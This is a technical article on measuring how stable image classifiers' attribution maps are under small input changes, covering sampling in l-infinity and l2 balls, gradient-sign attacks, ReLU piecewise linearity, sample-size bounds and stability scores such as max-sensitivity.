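# Sampling near an image to test how stable a classifier's explanations are

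## What is sampled and what counts as a stable explanation

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class. To explain a single prediction, researchers often compute an attribution map, which assigns each input dimension a number for how much it mattered to the prediction. The input dimensions of a colour photograph are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, so an image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. Many papers call this map a saliency map, and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) treats the two names as synonyms.

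An imperceptible change to an image can greatly alter its attribution map while the prediction stays the same. This weakness is well known, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still starts from it in proposing a new attribution method. A stability test measures the weakness directly. The tester collects many points close to the image, computes the map at each one, and compares these maps with the original image's map.

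### Scores, loss and gradient

Write S_c(x) for the score of class c on image x. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Training also needs a single number that is low when the network gets an image right, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. In terms of the scores,

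L(x) = −S_y(x) + log Σ_c exp S_c(x).

Explaining a classification means holding the network's weights fixed and varying the image, the reverse of training. The input gradient is the list of rates ∂L/∂x_i at which the loss L changes with each input value x_i. A class score can be used in place of the loss. One backward pass through the network computes all 268,203 rates.

The simplest attribution map is the gradient of the class score S_c with respect to the input image x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight w_i measures how much dimension i matters. Close to any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, even though the network as a whole is far from linear, and the slopes of that function are the gradient at the image. For display, they kept one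 value per pixel, the largest magnitude among the three colour channels.

They also differentiated the raw class score instead of the softmax probability, since a probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Differentiating the loss above gives −∇S_y + Σ_c p_c ∇S_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. A map of the loss therefore mixes in the gradients of competing classes, and may be more or less stable than a map of the score alone.

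Many other maps exist. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) divides recent methods into perturbation-based ones, which mask or alter parts of the input and record the effect, and gradient-based ones. The best-known extension of the gradient map is integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often a black one, to the image being explained.

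A stability test has to use the same explanation method for the original image and its neighbours. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Changing methods between the original and its neighbours would therefore produce large differences even if the images were identical.

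### A loss small enough to check by hand

Three dimensions are enough to show most of what can happen. Take the loss

L(x) = 2x₁ − 5(x₂ − 0.02)² − 0.5x₃

at the point x = (0, 0, 0). Its gradient is (2, −10(x₂ − 0.02), −0.5), which at this point equals (2, 0.2, −0.5). By magnitude the map ranks dimension 1 first, then dimension 3, then dimension 2. The signs carry separate information: raising x₁ or x₂ raises the loss, and raising x₃ lowers it.

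Only the gradient's second entry depends on the point where it is evaluated. It reaches zero at x₂ = 0.02 and is negative for larger x₂, so its sign at x₂ = 0.03 is the opposite of its sign at the starting point. Such a change between two points is called a sign flip. The entry grows as x₂ decreases, reaching 0.7 at x₂ = −0.05, which moves dimension 2 above dimension 3 in the ranking.

### Two kinds of neighbourhood

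The points near an image form an epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. What the ball looks like depends on how one measures distance. The l-infinity ball limits every input value separately:

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i.

The l2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change:

√( Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)² ) ≤ ε.

In three dimensions, the l∞ ball of radius ε is a cube, and the l2 ball of the same radius is a round ball that just fits inside it. In image space, a corner of the cube, where every value has moved by the full ε, lies at Euclidean distance ε√d from the centre, or about 518ε for d = 268,203. The l2 ball limits the Euclidean length of a change to ε, whether the change is concentrated in one pixel or spread thinly over all of them.

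Most work on attacks uses the l-infinity ball because, according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), it allows the widest range of changes for a given ε. A norm ball is a stand-in for the set of images that look the same to a person as the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose the l-infinity ball for this purpose and left richer notions of visual similarity to future work.

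### Gradient-sign attacks

Some of the points that a stability test can use come from research on attacks. An adversarial example is an input inside the ball that the classifier assigns to a different, wrong class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to produce one from a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇L(x)),

where sgn replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0. They named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

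If the loss were linear with slopes w, a change δ would add w·δ to it. The l-infinity ball limits each δ_i separately, so the loss rises most when every dimension moves by the full ε in the direction that raises it, which adds ε Σ|w_i|. This is why only the sign of each slope is used. Each term may be tiny, but there are hundreds of thousands of them. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the GoogLeNet network's classification of a photograph. Random noise of the same size usually changes the loss much less, because its contributions w_i δ_i are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel.

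On the toy loss with ε = 0.05, FGSM moves to (0.05, 0.05, −0.05) and raises the loss from −0.002 to 0.1205. This gain of 0.1225 is smaller than the 0.05 × 2.7 = 0.135 given by the linear formula because FGSM moves dimension 2 past its best value of 0.02.

Taking smaller steps and looking again at the gradient after each one repairs some of this. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated form, follows the rule

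x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sgn(∇L(x^t)) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point in it. For the l-infinity ball, Π simply clips each value. With α = 0.03 the toy loss gives (0.03, 0.03, −0.03) after one step. The second gradient entry has flipped sign there, so the next step takes x₂ back to 0 while the other two dimensions run into the wall: (0.05, 0, −0.05), with a loss of 0.123. The third step reaches 0.1245, against a true maximum of 0.125, and from then on x₂ hops between 0 and 0.03.

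In real networks nobody knows the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that the attack comes close to the best gradients can find. But an accurate estimate can take thousands of iterations, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

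The l2 ball needs a different step from the l-infinity ball, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the rules for both. The l2 step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, so dimensions with small slopes hardly move. From the toy starting point, an l2 step of length 0.05 leads to about (0.048, 0.005, −0.012), and x₂ stays well short of the sign flip that the l-infinity step crossed. Both attacks are designed to increase the loss, so finding the point where the map changes most requires maximising a different quantity.

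### Why gradient maps jump

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives of a class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel while they moved the image a very short way through pixel space in a random direction. The start and end images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The three derivatives still fluctuated by amounts that were significant relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

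A network's gradient can change sharply while its output barely changes, largely because of a component called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It outputs max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function equals x, with a slope of 1, until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1, with a slope of 0. Between x = 0.999 and x = 1.001, the output rises by only 0.001, but the gradient falls from 1 to 0.

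A large ReLU network has the same structure many times over. Once it is settled which units are on and which are off, the network is an ordinary linear function. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) writes it as

F(x) = A_P x + b_P for every x in the piece P,

where P is one of the many flat-sided regions that together fill the input space. The matrix A_P is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with a row set to zero for every unit that is off. Inside a piece the gradient is constant. At the border with the next piece a unit switches, a row vanishes or returns, and the gradient jumps.

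These borders can be very close to an image. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) reports the Euclidean distance from each test image to the nearest border. This distance is the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖₂ over all units, where z is the unit's input. For a small network trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits, the median distance was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a change of one grey level in one pixel. No two of the 10,000 test digits were in the same linear region.

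A short distance to the border shows that the gradient may soon change, but not by how much. When one unit among many thousands switches, the map may change very little, and Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring pieces can even have the same slopes.

The account also does not cover every network. ResNet101 uses ReLUs, so the gradient of its class scores is piecewise constant, but vision transformers such as ViT and DeiT3, and the convolutional network EfficientNet, use smooth substitutes for the ReLU. Their gradients don't have these jumps, though they can still change sharply over a short distance. The toy loss also has a sign flip even though it is smooth.

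A fluctuating map is still correct about slopes, since the gradient at a point is exactly the slope there. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that noisy maps describe the network faithfully, but favoured the view that the small-scale variation is mostly meaningless. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the output depends on, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. For example, the gradient of the one-unit network above is zero at x = 2 and at every point less than 1 away, so the map is perfectly stable. Yet it assigns no importance to the only input, even though raising that input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

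### Three questions about the map

Let D(x′) be the distance between the map at x′ and the map at the original image. A tester can judge stability by the average of D over the ball, its largest value there, or the share of the ball where D exceeds some tolerance.

For the toy loss, let D be the sum of the absolute changes in the three gradient entries at a point drawn uniformly from the l-infinity ball with ε = 0.05. Only the second entry changes, so D = 10|x₂|, which has an average of 0.25 and a maximum of 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.4, the map moves too far in 20% of the ball. Another map that shifts by 0.5 at half the points and stays the same at the rest has the same average and maximum, but it exceeds the tolerance at half the points.

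The result also depends on what counts as a change. In the toy ball, the sign of dimension 2 flips at the 30% of points where x₂ is above 0.02. The ranking changes at a different 20% of points, where x₂ is below −0.03.

Lee and colleagues measured both the average and the worst case on a real network, a ResNet-18 with 18 layers, trained on photographs from 256 categories. At that image size the exact distance to the nearest border was too expensive to compute, so they sampled. They summed the absolute changes in the gradient over an l-infinity ball, leaving out points that were not valid images:

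| Change in the gradient map | Median test image | Most extreme test image |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ball | 777.4 | 3,666.7 |
| Largest found in the ball | 1,118.2 | 5,473.5 |

At the median, the worst case is about 1.4 times the average. This gap is modest, but the true gap may be wider because a search over a finite sample can miss the maximum. The figures don't show how often the map moves too far, because the percentiles are taken across images, not across the points around one image. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how large the original gradients were, which is one reason to convert raw distances into a stability score.

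All three questions are about the map, not whether the predicted class changes. The derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues plotted fluctuated while the class stayed correct. The predicted class can also change while the map stays the same. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient map never changes, yet with 268,203 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, an FGSM step of 0.007 shifts its score by almost 19. Lee and colleagues make the general point that a stable gradient can be large or small, and that a large gradient helps an attacker whether or not it is stable.

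Before the test begins, testers need to decide how to handle points where the predicted class changes, since a map of the new class explains a different prediction. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by always taking the gradient of the correct class's score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) are stricter. In *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, they regard any point where the model's decision changes as useless for explaining the original decision.

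## Choosing the ball and drawing random points in it

Before drawing points, a tester has to choose a norm and a radius, and decide how to handle impossible pixel values and whether to keep points that the network puts in another class. Each choice can change the result. A typical input for an image classifier is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 dimensions. The square root of d, about 388, appears repeatedly in the geometry.

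### Norm and radius

The most common random test estimates max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution map over the ball. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely available software library that estimates it by sampling. Users can supply a sampler for any norm, but by default the library draws points uniformly from the l-infinity ball.

Papers don't always make the norm clear. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, defines max-sensitivity over all points with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r without specifying the norm. It then estimates the maximum by adding uniform noise between −r and r to the input, which samples an l-infinity ball. A reader who assumed the norm was Euclidean would greatly underestimate the size of the noise, which has a Euclidean length of about 224r on a 224 by 224 photograph.

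The same radius therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. In an l-infinity ball of radius 0.02, every value can move by 0.02. In an l2 ball of radius 0.02, a change spread evenly over the image moves each value by only 0.02/388, or about 0.00005. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 1/76 of a grey level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase it. For random points in an l2 ball to typically lie as far from the image as those in the l-infinity ball, the l2 radius must be 224 × 0.02 = 4.48.

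Common l-infinity radii are 0.02 in stability tests and 8/255 (about 0.031) in research on attacks. Their size can't be interpreted without the pixel scale. Some networks take values from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1. Many classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, take standardised values, calculated by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation, about 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1.

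| Pixel scale | 0.02 in grey levels | 8/255 in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5.1 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Standardised | about 1.1 | about 1.8 |

Applying a radius of 0.02 after standardising, rather than before, makes the ball less than a quarter as wide. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) specifies that images are rescaled to run from −1 to 1 before the 0.02 radius is applied, so each value can move by about two and a half grey levels. It uses 0.02 to match the default scale of its evaluation software. That makes results easier to compare, but doesn't show that 0.02 is the right size of neighbourhood for a given network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used 0.03 for a text classifier, where the radius doesn't measure a change in pixel values.

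No single radius is obviously right, so it makes sense to repeat the test at several. Knowing that a map is steady at a radius of one grey level but unrecognisable at five is more useful than knowing either result alone.

### Letting the radius grow with brightness

A constant radius lets black and white pixels change by up to the same amount. The limit can instead scale with the pixel value, for example |x′_i − x_i| ≤ r·x_i. With r = 0.1, a value of 0.9 can then change by up to 0.09, a value of 0.1 by only 0.01, and a black pixel, whose value is 0, can't change at all.

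The reason for such a rule is that a camera's shot noise grows with the amount of light. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested this kind of noise on VGG-19, an image classifier. They added no noise to pixels below a brightness threshold and gave each brighter pixel noise with a variance proportional to its value. The total amount of noise was the same for every image, so in an image with few bright pixels it was concentrated in those pixels. Across 30,000 ImageNet photographs, the amount needed to change the class in 15% of draws depended only weakly on this concentration. The main exceptions were images with a lot of white, which needed more noise than the theory predicted.

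That experiment measured the predicted class, so it doesn't show whether attribution maps are equally insensitive to where the noise goes. In a stability test, the scaled radius barely tests dark regions. If the photograph shows a black dog on snow, the test changes the snow and leaves the dog almost untouched. The scaled radius also depends on which shade has the value zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, so a limit proportional to |x_i| would keep mid-grey pixels fixed and let black pixels change as much as white ones. A constant radius only needs converting between scales, so it is the better default unless the tester wants to imitate a camera.

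### Impossible values and changed classes

When a pixel value is near 0 or 1, part of the ball lies outside the set of valid images. For example, with a radius of 0.02, a value of 0.99 could move to 1.01, which is above the maximum of 1. The usual remedy is to clip, replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. Clipping moves a value back towards the original, so the point stays in the ball under either norm. For standardised inputs, the valid range differs by colour channel, so it is simplest to add the noise and clip before standardising.

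Clipped draws are no longer uniform, however. If a value starts at 0, clipping sets half of its draws to exactly 0. In the l-infinity ball, we can avoid this by drawing each value uniformly from the valid part of its interval, between max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε). Discarding every image that contains an invalid value would also give the right distribution, but it is infeasible because with only 1,000 pure black values in the photograph, a draw would be kept with probability 2^(−1000).

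A class filter is a stricter kind of selection. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) defines max-sensitivity over a neighbourhood that contains only the points within radius r for which the model gives the same output as for the original. This filter suits a tester who wants to know whether the explanation of a particular decision is stable.

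But the filter can also hide instability. If the network changes its class at 40% of the points and gives identical maps at the other 60%, the filtered test will show perfect stability. A filtered score should therefore always be reported with the share of points removed.

Random draws from a small ball usually include few points that the classifier assigns to a different class. Franceschi and colleagues enlarged the ball around each of 200 ImageNet photographs until VGG-19 assigned a different class to 1.5% of uniform draws. The radius this required was on the order of √d times the distance to the nearest differently classified point. They also found that most photographs kept their class after quantisation to 3 bits, which visibly damages an image. A filter that removes differently classified points discards far more when the points come from an attack.

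### Staying in the same linear piece

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so one could also define two images as neighbours when they lie in the same region, whatever the distance between them. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) starts from this idea to repair integrated gradients.

Their example is a function of two inputs with slopes (1, 3) while both inputs are at most 1, and slopes (3, 1) once both are greater than 1. With a reference at (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns scores of (2.5, 3.5) to the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) to the point (4, 4). The function has the same slopes at both points, but the input ranked more important changes from the second to the first. The two scores are equal at (2, 2), so points just either side of it get opposite rankings even though their gradients are identical. This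 happens because part of the integration line runs through the piece with slopes (1, 3). If the reference is in the same piece as the point and equally far from it in both inputs, the scores always have a ratio of 3 to 1.

Finding the actual piece around a photograph is hard, so Yang and colleagues instead grouped the training images by how similar the network's class scores for them were. They chose 9 groups for the network VGG-16 and 7 for ResNet-34. To explain a new image, their method finds the image's group, draws 20 reference images from representatives of that group, and evaluates the gradient at one random point on the line from each reference to the image.

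This gave good maps by their own tests. One test restores pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's output recovers. Their method scored 0.487 on VGG-16 and 0.547 on ResNet-34, against 0.484 and 0.531 for the closest competitor. The reverse test removes pixels, and a lower score is better. On ResNet-34, the plain gradient scored 0.175 on this test, better than their method's 0.257. Both tests measure faithfulness rather than stability.

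The images in each group produce roughly similar output, but the groups are not linear pieces in any strict sense. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so nine groups hold over 140,000 photographs each on average. These photographs are very unlikely to share linear pieces, since not even the test digits in Lee and colleagues' small network did.

The exact linear piece would also be of little use for testing a gradient map, because the gradient is constant inside a piece and every network would pass. The test has to cross the borders between pieces, and sampling within a radius lets it do that. Sampling within a piece does make sense as a check on integrated gradients, because that map can change even where the gradient doesn't.

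### Drawing the points

Uniform sampling means that every part of the ball has a chance of being drawn in proportion to its volume. For the l-infinity ball the procedure is short:

1. For each input dimension, draw a number uniformly between −ε and ε, independently of the others.
2. Add these numbers to the image, then clip if necessary.

The l2 ball takes more care, because the limit applies to all the dimensions together. Drawing from the surrounding cube and keeping whatever falls inside the ball works in three dimensions, where the ball fills 52% of the cube. In 150,528 dimensions a typical draw from the cube has length 224ε, so essentially nothing would ever fall inside. The standard method chooses the direction and the distance separately:

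1. Draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving a vector g.
2. Divide g by its length. The result is a random direction, with no direction favoured over another.
3. Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and move a distance ε·U^(1/d) in that direction.

The exponent is needed because volume grows as the d-th power of the radius. Moving a distance ε·U instead would crowd the points around the image.

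Instead of drawing points from a ball, the tester can add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value in the image. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, uses this kind of noise. The normal density falls off as exp(−t²/2σ²) but never reaches zero, so the noise has no hard boundary and there is no ball over which to estimate the largest change. The tester can still report the average change or the share of draws in which the change exceeds a tolerance, both of which are relative to the noise distribution.

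Gaussian noise with σ = ε/√3 gives each value the same variance as a uniform draw from an l-infinity ball of radius ε, but it moves about 8.3% of the values (around 12,500 of the 150,528) by more than ε. The largest single change is typically about 2.6ε. Clipping these changes to ±ε would keep the points within the ball but concentrate them on its boundary.

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) prefer the soft boundary for studying predicted classes. A hard ball has to shrink to exclude even one rare exception, and finding such exceptions takes an exhaustive search. The share of Gaussian draws that keep the class is easy to estimate. They define an image's persistence as the largest σ such that, at every smaller σ, at least a chosen share of the draws (usually 70%) keep the original class. A bisection search finds this value by repeatedly halving an interval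 between a σ that is small enough and one that is too large.

A stability tester could use persistence to set a separate noise level for each image, some fixed fraction below the level at which the predicted class starts to change. This would reduce the need for a class filter, but it would make scores harder to compare, since images whose class changes easily would be tested with less noise.

### Where the points land

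In high dimensions, uniform draws from an l2 ball almost all lie at its surface. The inner ball of radius s holds a share (s/ε)^d of the volume. That share equals one half when

s/ε = 2^(−1/d) ≈ 1 − (ln 2)/d = 1 − 0.0000046.

So half of the volume lies within about 0.0005% of the radius from the surface. A bound that Bell and colleagues use implies that at most about one draw in 1,800 lies more than 0.005% of the radius below the surface. For practical purposes, a sample from the l2 ball contains only points at distance ε. It doesn't directly show how the map behaves closer to the image, which is another reason to repeat the test at smaller radii.

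Gaussian draws behave similarly despite having no boundary. Their length is close to σ√d, or 388σ. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) quotes a standard upper bound of 2·exp(−t²/2) on the chance that the length differs from its average by more than tσ. With t = 4, fewer than one draw in 1,000 differs from the average length by more than about 1%. Setting σ = ε/388 therefore gives nearly the same points as drawing from an l2 ball of radius ε. Bell and colleagues expected no important qualitative difference between the two, though their simulated Gaussian lengths were a little more spread out.

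The volume of the l-infinity ball is also concentrated near its surface, but this means less because a point is near the surface of a cube as soon as one value has moved by almost the full ε. With 150,528 values, that nearly always happens, even though values move by only ε/2 on average. The draws also form a thin shell in Euclidean distance, 224ε from the centre, give or take about a quarter of ε. The corners are well outside this shell, at 388ε. A draw lands in the part of the cube nearest a given corner only if it has the right sign in every dimension, which has probability 2^(−150,528).

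### What random draws miss

A linear score shows how much this can matter. Give every dimension the same weight w, so that S(x) = w·Σx_i. The worst corner, which is where an FGSM step lands, changes the score by wεd. In a uniform draw, where the contributions mostly cancel, each one has a standard deviation of wε/√3 and their sum has one of wε√(d/3). The ratio of the worst change to this standard deviation is

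wεd / (wε√(d/3)) = √(3d) = 672.

Drawing more points hardly helps. Among 1,000 draws, the largest change is usually between three and four standard deviations, or about half a percent of the worst case. Only about one draw in 100 billion reaches even 1% of the worst case in a given direction.

Equal weights give the largest ratio for this ball. For general weights, the ratio is √3 · Σ|w_i| / √(Σw_i²). If the score depends on only one input value, the ratio falls to √3, and a handful of draws will come close to the maximum. In the l2 ball, the ratio is about 388 for any weights, because that ball is the same in every direction.

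This cancellation explains why Franceschi and colleagues had to enlarge the ball so much before random noise changed the class. For directed changes, Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single gradient step is very likely to change the class in convolutional networks with random, untrained weights and smooth activation functions. For most inputs, the step needed is of the order of the image's length divided by √d. Ignoring constants, that is about a quarter of a percent of the length at this image size.

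For a stability test, what matters is the change in the gradient, which depends on curvature. For a smooth function and a small change δ,

∇L(x + δ) ≈ ∇L(x) + Hδ,

where H is the Hessian, the d-by-d table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which gradient entry i changes as x_j changes. The toy loss 2x₁ − 5(x₂ − 0.02)² − 0.5x₃ has a Hessian with a single non-zero entry, −10, in the second row and column. That is why its map changed by exactly 10|x₂|.

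If δ is drawn uniformly from the l-infinity ball, the root-mean-square of D, the Euclidean length of Hδ, is (ε/√3)·‖H‖_F, where ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H. Random draws therefore measure the total curvature, while the worst case also depends on how that curvature is arranged, so the gap between the two can be small or very large. The table gives the change found by random draws as a share of the true maximum.

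| Where the curvature lies | Typical draw | Largest of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in every dimension | 58% | 58% |
| In one input value only | 58% | over 99% |
| Equal in 1% of directions, including one towards a corner | 6% | 6% |
| Along one direction towards a corner | 0.15% | 0.5% |

With equal curvature in every dimension, Hδ is a multiple of δ, so D depends only on the draw's distance from the image. A random draw has length 224ε and a corner has length 388ε, a ratio of 1/√3, or 58%. Since every draw has nearly the same length, a thousand draws give nearly the same maximum as one. A sampled maximum that hardly changes as N grows is therefore no evidence that the sample has found the true maximum.

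When only one input value has curvature, as in the toy loss, the result varies from draw to draw and a modest sample gets close to the maximum. The last row is the dangerous case because all the curvature lies along one direction that is spread evenly over the whole image, and random draws have almost no component along it. The calculation and the ratio of 672 are the same as for the linear score.

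Real networks need not resemble any of these rows. The formula is also limited because the Hessian of a class score is zero inside each linear piece of a ReLU network, so at best H stands for the combined effect of many small jumps in the gradient at the borders between pieces. Some indirect evidence on which row is closer to the truth comes from Franceschi and colleagues, who plotted cross-sections of a deep network's class boundaries along random directions and found them almost flat. Little curvature anywhere would produce this result, but so would a lot of curvature along a few directions that random cross-sections miss.

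### How many draws are enough

Random sampling is much better at estimating how common a failure is. Call a draw a failure if its map changes by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, and let p be the share of the ball where that happens. If the draws are independent, the chance that N of them all pass is (1 − p)^N. When no failure turns up, the tester can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The remaining values satisfy

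p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for all but the smallest samples it is close to 3/N.

| Draws without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so a thousand draws with no failures give the same bound for a photograph of 150,528 values as for the three-dimensional toy loss. If the sample contains failures, the bound comes from the binomial distribution in the same way. One failure in ten draws gives a bound of 39%.

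Ten draws is a realistic number. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) used 10 uniform draws with a radius of 0.02 to compare the max-sensitivity of their attribution method with that of integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs. They warn that the maximum over a sample does not bound the worst case. Ten draws may be enough to compare two methods over many images, but they are far too few to declare one explanation stable, because a map that fails in a quarter of the ball would still pass all ten draws about 5.6% of the time.

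The same formula applies to a sampled maximum, even without a tolerance. With 95% confidence, the map changes by more than the largest change found in N draws on at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N) of the ball. With ten draws, the change may therefore exceed the reported max-sensitivity on up to 26% of the ball, by an amount that can't be determined from the sample.

Pooling draws from many images gives a tighter bound, but only on the average failure rate across those images. If ten draws on each of 64 images all pass, the 640 draws put that average below 0.47%. One image could still fail over 26% of its ball, because that would add only 0.4 percentage points to the average.

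Every such bound applies to the distribution from which the points were drawn. If points whose class changes are discarded, N is the number of points kept, and the bound covers only the part of the ball where the class stays the same. With Gaussian noise, p is a probability under that noise, not a fraction of a ball's volume.

Computing time limits how many points a tester can draw. A gradient map takes one backward pass per draw, so 1,000 draws are practical for a single image. Integrated gradients with 20 steps needs 20,000 passes for the same sample. Ruling out a failure region that fills a millionth of the ball takes about three million draws without a failure, unless the tester uses a method such as subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones.

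## Turning the sampled explanations into a stability score

A stability score reduces the maps at the original image and at N sampled points to a single number. Published methods for doing this vary so much that two papers can use "max-sensitivity" for different quantities, even when they test the same network.

### Average and maximum change

Write Φ(x) for the attribution map at x. The two simplest scores use the plain distance between maps:

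average sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_k ‖Φ(x^(k)) − Φ(x)‖,

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ over all x′ in the ball.

The average describes what happens to a typical noisy copy of the image, and the maximum describes what happens to the worst one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) define max-sensitivity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They also report an "average sensitivity", but this is max-sensitivity averaged over 50 images.

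If each value in the toy loss 2x₁ − 5(x₂ − 0.02)² − 0.5x₃ can now move by up to 0.1, the distance between the maps is still 10|x₂|, with a maximum of 1.0 and an average of 0.5 under uniform draws. The expected value of the largest distance in N draws is N/(N + 1), which is 0.91 for ten draws and 0.98 for fifty. A sampled maximum therefore tends to rise with the number of draws even when the map is unchanged. The sampled average doesn't have this bias, but with ten draws its standard error is about 0.09.

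The average can hide rare failures. A map that changes by 10 at one point in a hundred and not at all elsewhere has the same average change, 0.1, as a map that changes by 0.1 everywhere. The sampled maximum depends on a single draw, and after ten draws, points in up to 26% of the ball may still produce larger changes. Both scores also depend on the scale of the map. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 10 leaves every predicted class the same but makes a gradient map look ten times less stable.

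Neither score measures whether a reader would interpret the map differently. In the toy map, dimension 2 has a larger magnitude than dimension 3 wherever x₂ is below −0.03 or above 0.07, which is half of the ball. The map has moved by only 0.31 at x₂ = −0.031, where the two dimensions have swapped order, but by 0.6 at x₂ = 0.06, where their order is unchanged.

Stability alone doesn't show that a map is informative, and a relatively faithful map can be unstable. Yeh and colleagues built one map to minimise infidelity, the mean squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. On ImageNet photographs, it had the lowest infidelity of the methods they tested, 0.04 against 0.25 for a gradient-based map, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33 against 1.16.

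### Dividing by the distance moved

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed an earlier score in 2018, the local Lipschitz estimate. It divides the change in the map by the change in the image:

max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) restates it with the maximum taken only over nearby points that keep the predicted class. The result is a rate, the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image. If this rate is K in a ball of radius r, and the rate and max-sensitivity use the same norm for distances between images, max-sensitivity is at most K·r. On the toy loss the rate is 10 at any radius, so for a radius of 0.1 the bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, exactly the maximum.

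Jumps in a ReLU network's gradient can make the Lipschitz ratio very large. In the one-unit network whose gradient falls from 1 to 0 at x = 1, a step from x = 0.999 to just over the border changes the map by 1 over a distance of about 0.001, so the ratio is about 1,000. Starting from 0.9999, the ratio is about 10,000. Max-sensitivity is 1 in both cases. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the map's values are bounded, whereas the Lipschitz ratio may not.

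In practice, random sampling rarely finds these huge ratios. Uniform draws from an l-infinity ball around a photograph nearly all lie at about the same Euclidean distance from it, so the sampled Lipschitz estimate is roughly the sampled max-sensitivity divided by a constant. It doesn't detect a border much closer to the image than these points unless the tester also samples at much smaller radii.

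The ratio also depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every entry of a gradient map shrinks by a factor of 255 and every distance between images grows by the same factor. The ratio then falls by a factor of 65,025 for the same network and photograph, so the value close to 1 that Agarwal and colleagues consider desirable means little for an unnormalised gradient map.

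### Dividing by the change inside the network

Agarwal and colleagues have a more basic objection to the Lipschitz estimate. It assumes that a network behaves the same way on similar inputs, and when that is false, a faithful explanation ought to change. They illustrate this with a network of 100 hidden units trained on a simple two-class problem. When they perturbed test points without changing the predicted class, some of the perturbed points had hidden activations closer to those of the other class. An explanation that stayed the same there would hide a real difference in how the network reached its answer.

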